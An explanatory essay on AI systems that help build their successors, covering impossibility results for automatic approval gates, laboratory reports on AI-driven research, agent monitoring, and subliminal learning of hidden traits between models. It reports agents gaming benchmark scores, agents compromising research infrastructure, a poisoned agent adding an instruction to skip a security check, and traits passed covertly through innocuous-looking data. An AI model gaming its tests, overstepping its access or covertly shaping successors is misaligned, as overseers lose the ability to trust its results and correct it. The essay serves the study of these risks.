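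The meta agents learned, among other things, to keep records. One wrote a tool that compared recent average scores with older ones, and others kept notes for later versions. One note recorded that the latest paper reviewer had accepted 94% of papers and that its accuracy had dropped from 61% to 52%. It attributed this to overcorrection in the previous edit, and the next version set stricter rules for rejecting papers. Notes like this gave successors the reasons for earlier changes, which would have been hard to work out from the code.

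Hyperagents could change far more of themselves than agents in the earlier system could, but they couldn't change the evaluator, the task data, the language model or the number of rounds. They could change the rule for choosing parents only in some preliminary trials. The researchers kept these parts fixed for safety and so that they could compare runs.

The agents also ran in a restricted environment without general internet access, which makes it hard for them to get another machine to do what they can't. This deals with one of the objections to hard-wired goals, but it doesn't stop an agent from exploiting a flaw in the test. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the final test tasks secret doesn't prevent agents from gaming the scores used during the run.

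### What an automatic test can guarantee

A better benchmark would have caught some of these problems. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask whether any automatic test could catch all of them. They consider a *gate*, a program that takes a current agent $p$ and a proposed successor $q$ and decides whether to accept $q$. The gate should be *sound*, meaning it never accepts a successor that isn't better, and *complete*, meaning it never rejects one that is.

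They show that no gate can be both, even when "better" has a very simple meaning. An agent's true score $J$ is 1 if it eventually outputs 1 when given the input 0, and its score is 0 if it does anything else, including running forever. Let $p$ output 0, so that $J(p) = 0$. Now let $q$ be a program that runs the gate on the pair $p$ and $q$, and then does the opposite of what the gate expects:

$$q \text{ outputs } \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the gate accepts } q,\\ 1 & \text{if the gate rejects } q. \end{cases}$$

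If the gate accepts $q$, then $q$ scores 0 and is not an improvement, so the gate isn't sound. If the gate rejects $q$, then $q$ scores 1 and is an improvement, so the gate isn't complete. The American logician Stephen Kleene proved that a program can refer to itself in this way, much as Löb's proof uses a sentence that refers to itself.

The argument assumes that the gate always reaches a decision, that it must be right about every possible program, and that there is no limit on how long an agent may run. The true score can be almost anything, as long as it depends only on what an agent does and at least two agents have different scores that can be ranked. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this first result is close to Rice's theorem. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's reply to that theorem applies here too, since a builder can consider only successors that it knows how to judge and accept that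 it will miss others.

Moser and colleagues then make the gate's job easier. Instead of judging every proposal, the gate only has to find one improvement if the list of proposals contains any, and it can read the code of the program that writes the list. This is also impossible in general, because the list can contain a single promising candidate that outputs 0 if the gate picks it and 1 otherwise.

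Randomness doesn't help either. If a gate flipped coins and gave the wrong answer at most a third of the time, another program could run it on every possible sequence of flips and take the majority answer. That program would be a perfect gate without any randomness, which the first result rules out. Hiding the gate makes it harder for a proposer to construct the troublesome candidate, but the candidate still exists. This fits what happened with the hidden marker checker, where secrecy made cheating less common but didn't end it.

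A gate can be sound simply by rejecting everything, or complete by accepting everything. A gate that requires a proof of improvement, as a Gödel machine does, is sound if its proof system is sound. But it misses infinitely many real improvements, because proving that $q$ is better than $p$ may require proving that $p$ runs forever, and no fixed proof system can prove this for every program that runs forever.

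The impossibility disappears if agents are scored only on what they do within $T$ steps and the number of proposals is fixed. The gate can then run each proposal for $T$ steps and compare the results. The self-referring candidate no longer works, because it would have to run the gate to determine the gate's decision. That takes longer than $T$ steps, so the candidate runs out of time and scores 0.

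The coding agents are in roughly this position, since each run has a time limit and there are only 80 or 100 proposals. Their scores also vary by chance, because language models don't always give the same answer, so the exact guarantee doesn't carry over to them. The impossibility results therefore have little bearing on these systems. They rule out a perfect test for arbitrary programs when the test is itself a fixed program that always halts. A person isn't such a program, so the results don't constrain a gate that consults people, though people wouldn't necessarily judge better.

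### When the score rises and the agent gets worse

Even a perfect gate for the limited score can approve a series of harmful changes. Moser and colleagues prove this with a simple construction that uses no self-reference and no adversary. It has ten tasks and a benchmark that counts only answers given before a time limit. The true score counts every correct answer, however late. The first version of the agent solves all ten tasks, but too slowly for the benchmark. Each new version solves one task quickly but stops solving another.

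| Version | Solved in time | Solved late | Not solved | Benchmark score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| After 1 update | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| After 2 updates | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| After 5 updates | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update takes two slow tasks, speeds one up and leaves the agent unable to do the other. This raises the benchmark score by 1 and lowers the true score by 1. The gate accepts all five updates, and it measures the benchmark gain correctly each time. In general, with $2k$ tasks, the benchmark score can rise from 0 to $k$ while the true score falls from $2k$ to $k$.

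The result assumes that late answers are worth something. If the people using the agent need an answer within the benchmark's time limit, the benchmark measures what they want and nothing has been lost. Moser and colleagues also built the series by hand, so they show that such a decline can happen, but not how often. Still, most benchmarks leave out something their users care about, and it could be lost over a series of updates in the same way. For a coding agent, that might be security or readable code.

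Comparing every version with a fixed standard limited the drift in the example of a hundred small edits, but it doesn't help here. The benchmark never changes and the gate makes no errors, but the gate doesn't test everything that matters, and losses add up in the part it doesn't test.

Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally retesting with a longer limit, which would reveal the missing answers. An archive would make the retest more useful because it would still contain the first version, which would score lowest under the short limit but highest under the long one. A single program that had replaced itself five times would have no earlier version to return to.

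Agent 114 would have kept scoring 2.0 however long it ran, so a longer limit would not have exposed it. People had to look at the edit itself. Zhang and colleagues warn that self-modifying systems could eventually change much faster than people can audit them.

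## Language models trained with the help of earlier models

The coding agents rewrote the program around a language model but did not change the model itself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, now use their existing models to help build new ones. Here the successor is a newly trained network. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called *weights*, that are set during training, not by hand.

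Training usually has two stages. *Pretraining* starts from random weights and adjusts them until the network predicts text well, which produces a *base model*. *Fine-tuning* adjusts the base model's weights further, using selected examples or rewards, until the model behaves more as the company wants. A successor can therefore be built from the same base model as its predecessor or from a new one.

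### How much of the sequence of agents is left

In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's sequence, A2 designs, approves and builds A1, then hands over to it. In a laboratory, the existing model writes code, runs experiments and can produce training examples for the next model, while the staff decide what to build, judge the result and choose when to release it. As in the Darwin Gödel Machine, nobody needs the existing model's consent.

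Like an agent that builds a successor and hands over to it, each model passes on the job of helping to build the next. Goal stability still matters, but the standard is what the company wants, and the parent's goal matters only if it affects the successor. Something like the Vingean principle also applies to the company, since it has to approve a model without knowing what the model will write. The Löbian obstacle doesn't arise, because nobody asks for a proof.

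An agent that patches one routine can reuse what it has proved about the others. That saving doesn't carry over to language models, because fine-tuning can shift any of the weights, and a new base model has none of its parent's weights. *Barnacles* can't be found by comparing texts either, since the goal isn't stored as text. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* cites evidence that even harmless-looking fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety. It also finds that researchers who test reusable methods of improvement pay more attention to gains in ability than to whether the constraints survive.

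### Doing the work

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). Anthropic also asks each new Claude release to speed up a program that trains a small AI model, without failing a fixed set of checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program run about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast.

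Another of Anthropic's experiments is directly relevant to successors because it tested whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The lowest useful result is what the weak supervisor achieves alone, and the highest is what the strong model achieves when it learns from correct answers. If those were 60% and 80%, recovering a quarter of the gap would mean reaching 65%. Two researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents designed all their own experiments and recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing.

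That is an impressive result on the parent's own problem, but people chose the question and wrote the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. The researchers also had correct answers to score against, which a parent wouldn't have when supervising a successor on work the parent can't do.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, introduces a regular estimate of how much of Anthropic's AI research and development is done by AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the estimate uses a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude had not reached full autonomy, in which it would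 find a problem, solve it, test the solution and deploy it unaided, in any area that Anthropic measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI assess work that AI produced.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labour. It reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 working days of agent time for every day of human work. OpenAI says it now has an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a researcher a few days. People still stepped in at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

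The newest evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR credits AI with roughly 80% of the acceleration, and that staff told METR they use the models mainly as assistants. METR did see "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

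Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts by saying that the details would help others go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

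### Choosing the goal and approving the result

People at both companies still decide the goals of the research. Anthropic says that its staff no longer need to tell Claude how to solve a problem, but that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals are worth pursuing. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the share measures the amount of text, and a one-line instruction can determine a team's work for a month.

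Anthropic tried to measure judgement more directly. It picked 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point and asked each what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the answers against what the researcher had done. The judge preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

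So the models can't yet take over choosing the direction of research. They may still influence it, since a researcher who accepts a series of sensible next steps they suggest can end up on a project that nobody explicitly chose.

Keeping humans in charge of approval is harder, because there is so much to approve. Anthropic reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads each proposed change before it joins the company's code, and Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Anthropic's engineers had missed those bugs in their own code, so the estimate is weak evidence of how often Claude would catch mistakes made by Claude, since the reviewer may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code.

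Automated systems have also taken on much of the work of supervising agents. Mint reports that in August about 30,000 agents were running at any moment on Anthropic's main internal platform, and that a monitor checked every action before it took effect. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 over the month. A separate system reviewed the records afterwards and passed about 50 cases a week to people.

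People still make the largest decisions. OpenAI says its staff decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. After its agents compromised part of its research infrastructure in July, it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August it also restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, because of possible cyber abilities. The computing power assigned to Astra experiments fell by 59.2% in a week, but other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so holding back one successor can leave the overall effort to build successors almost unchanged.

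A company that approves its own models also interprets its own rules. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. A company with a product to release has a reason to interpret its rules generously, unlike the program that applies the criterion of action in the formal models. This is a good argument for outside reviewers who can see the evidence.

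### Improvement without a self-improver

K. Eric Drexler anticipated much of this arrangement in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Most earlier writers had pictured a single agent that becomes more capable by transforming itself. Drexler started instead from the way AI already improved. Researchers propose a design, write the code, collect data, train a system and test it, then use what they learned to do the next project better.

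Each of those is a separate task with its own product, so machines can take them over one at a time. Suppose one program proposes network designs, another trains them and a third looks for faults. The next fault-finder may use a better design and then help improve the next round of designs. Each improvement helps produce the next, so progress could become extremely fast. The research process as a whole improves, but none of the three programs has edited itself or planned for its own future. Drexler calls the end point *comprehensive AI services*, a large collection of systems that each do a bounded job, including developing new systems.

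Drexler claimed that rapid improvement doesn't require a self-transforming agent, though he didn't claim that nobody could build one. If he is right, people may never face the question of whether an agent would preserve its goal through a handover, since no agent in the process needs a long-term goal. People can supply the direction and focus on what the new systems will do in the world, without inspecting every step of basic research.

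The laboratories' accounts support his main point. Thousands of agents and several teams of people build another model, rather than Claude rebuilding itself, and both companies were getting faster at this before any system could do the whole job. His description is less accurate in other respects. The designer, the programmer and the fault-finder are now often copies of the same model, so a flaw in that model can affect every stage. Systems given a limited job also don't always keep to it, as shown by the agents that compromised OpenAI's infrastructure.

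The argument explains how improvement can happen without an agent that wants to improve, but it doesn't address what the research produces, which may still be an agent and may have a goal that nobody intended. *When AI builds itself* raises the possibility that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors. For that to happen, some trait of the parent model has to reach the successor even though people choose and check the training data.

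### A trait hidden in lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues found one way a language model can pass a trait to another model in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), which re-examines the effect, describes the design. A model, the teacher, is instructed to display some trait, such as being obsessed with cats. It then does an unrelated task, such as continuing the sequence 845, 778, 982. The researchers fine-tune a second model, the student, on the teacher's output, and the student sometimes takes on the trait. One student answered "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked for its favourite animal.

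The student's training data never mentioned cats, so the obvious precaution of filtering out mentions of the trait would remove nothing. A person who read every line would see only numbers. The trait must be carried by which numbers the teacher tends to produce, a pattern that means nothing to a reader.

The effect depends on the teacher and the student starting from the same model, and Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why. A made-up network with two weights, $u$ and $v$, illustrates the idea. Its preference for cats is $u$, and its output in a counting task is $u + v$. Both weights are 0 in the base model. Training the teacher to prefer cats raises $u$ to 1, which also raises its counting output to 1.

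A student with the same base starts by answering 0 in the counting task and is trained to answer 1. Both weights affect the answer equally, so training raises each to 0.5. The student now answers 1, and its preference for cats has also risen from 0 to 0.5, although its training included no questions about animals.

Now take a student that starts with $u = 0$ and $v = 3$. Its answer is 3 and has to come down to 1, so training lowers each weight by 1, leaving $u$ at −1. The same training from the same teacher has made this student like cats less.

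The general argument works in the same way. Let the teacher and the student both start from weights $\theta_0$, and let a little training move the teacher to $\theta_0 + \varepsilon d$, where $d$ is the direction of the change and $\varepsilon$ is small. Let $J$ be the matrix that records how strongly each weight affects each output on the student's training task. To a close approximation, the two models' outputs then differ by $\varepsilon J d$. If the student takes one small training step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

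$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\varepsilon\, J^{\top} J d,$$

and the part of this change that lies along the teacher's direction is proportional to

$$\Delta\theta \cdot d = \eta\,\varepsilon\, \lVert J d \rVert^2 \geq 0.$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the task is about. If the teacher improved its score on some objective by following the gradient, the student's step also improves that score or leaves it unchanged, again to a close approximation. If the student starts from different weights, its $J$ and the gap it has to close both differ, so its step could move against the teacher's change.

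The theorem covers a single small step, whereas fine-tuning takes many. It also applies to a teacher whose weights have changed, but the cat-loving teacher differed from its student only in the instruction it was given, so the theorem explains that experiment by analogy at best. It gives the direction in which the student moves, but not how far.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models and also in Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model with public weights. Schrodi and colleagues then found it in Google's Gemma 3 4B, so it isn't limited to one company's models. But *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones. This is compatible with the theorem,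 because a student that trains all its weights could move in the teacher's direction by too little to notice. If the paper is right, a laboratory that fine-tunes whole networks has much less reason to worry about the effect. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the results with GPT models depend on LoRA.

### Same base, different base

If a laboratory builds a successor on its parent's base model and trains it partly on the parent's output, removing objectionable text from that output may not be enough, because a trait can pass through text that looks harmless. It would be safer to check which model produced the data and how that model behaves, as well as what the data contain. An inherited fault in a coding agent is easier to deal with. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* describes an experiment in which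 a poisoned benchmark led an agent to add a standing instruction to skip a security check. Its successors kept the instruction even after further rounds on a clean benchmark, but anyone who opened the file could read it.

Salib argued that an AI couldn't hand on a goal that it couldn't find among its own weights, but here a trait passes from one model to another without anybody finding it. Even so, a parent model could hardly rely on this effect to preserve its goals, because the student inherits the trait only sometimes, and a fondness for cats is much simpler than a goal that has to guide a long series of decisions.

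A trait inherited this way also doesn't grow stronger with each model. In the two-weight example, a third model that starts from the same base and learns from the student's numbers ends up with $u$ at 0.5 too, so it likes cats as much as the student does. The misalignment in Anthropic's scenario would become more frequent only if some other part of the process favoured it, such as a test that misaligned models pass more easily.

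A parent can pass on a trait without wanting to shape its successor. The teacher was only told to love cats and given a list of numbers to continue, and the theorem holds for any outputs the teacher produces. To test whether a model tries to pass on its goals, researchers would have to tell it in some runs that its output will train a successor, and check whether this changes the output in a way that makes the trait more likely to carry over. The parent AI Salib describes, which worries about what its successor will want, would have a reason to behave differently in those runs.

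Current evidence suggests that a successor with a different base model doesn't inherit traits hidden in the parent's output, but it can still learn anything the output expresses openly. If Claude's answers flattered the reader, a model that shared no weights with Claude could learn to flatter from them, just as it could from human text. Filtering can help in this case because the flattery is visible in the text. A laboratory could test for hidden traits by training two students on the same data, one with the parent's base model and one with a different base. A trait that appeared in both would probably be visible in the text, while one that appeared only in the first would be a reason to examine the parent more closely.
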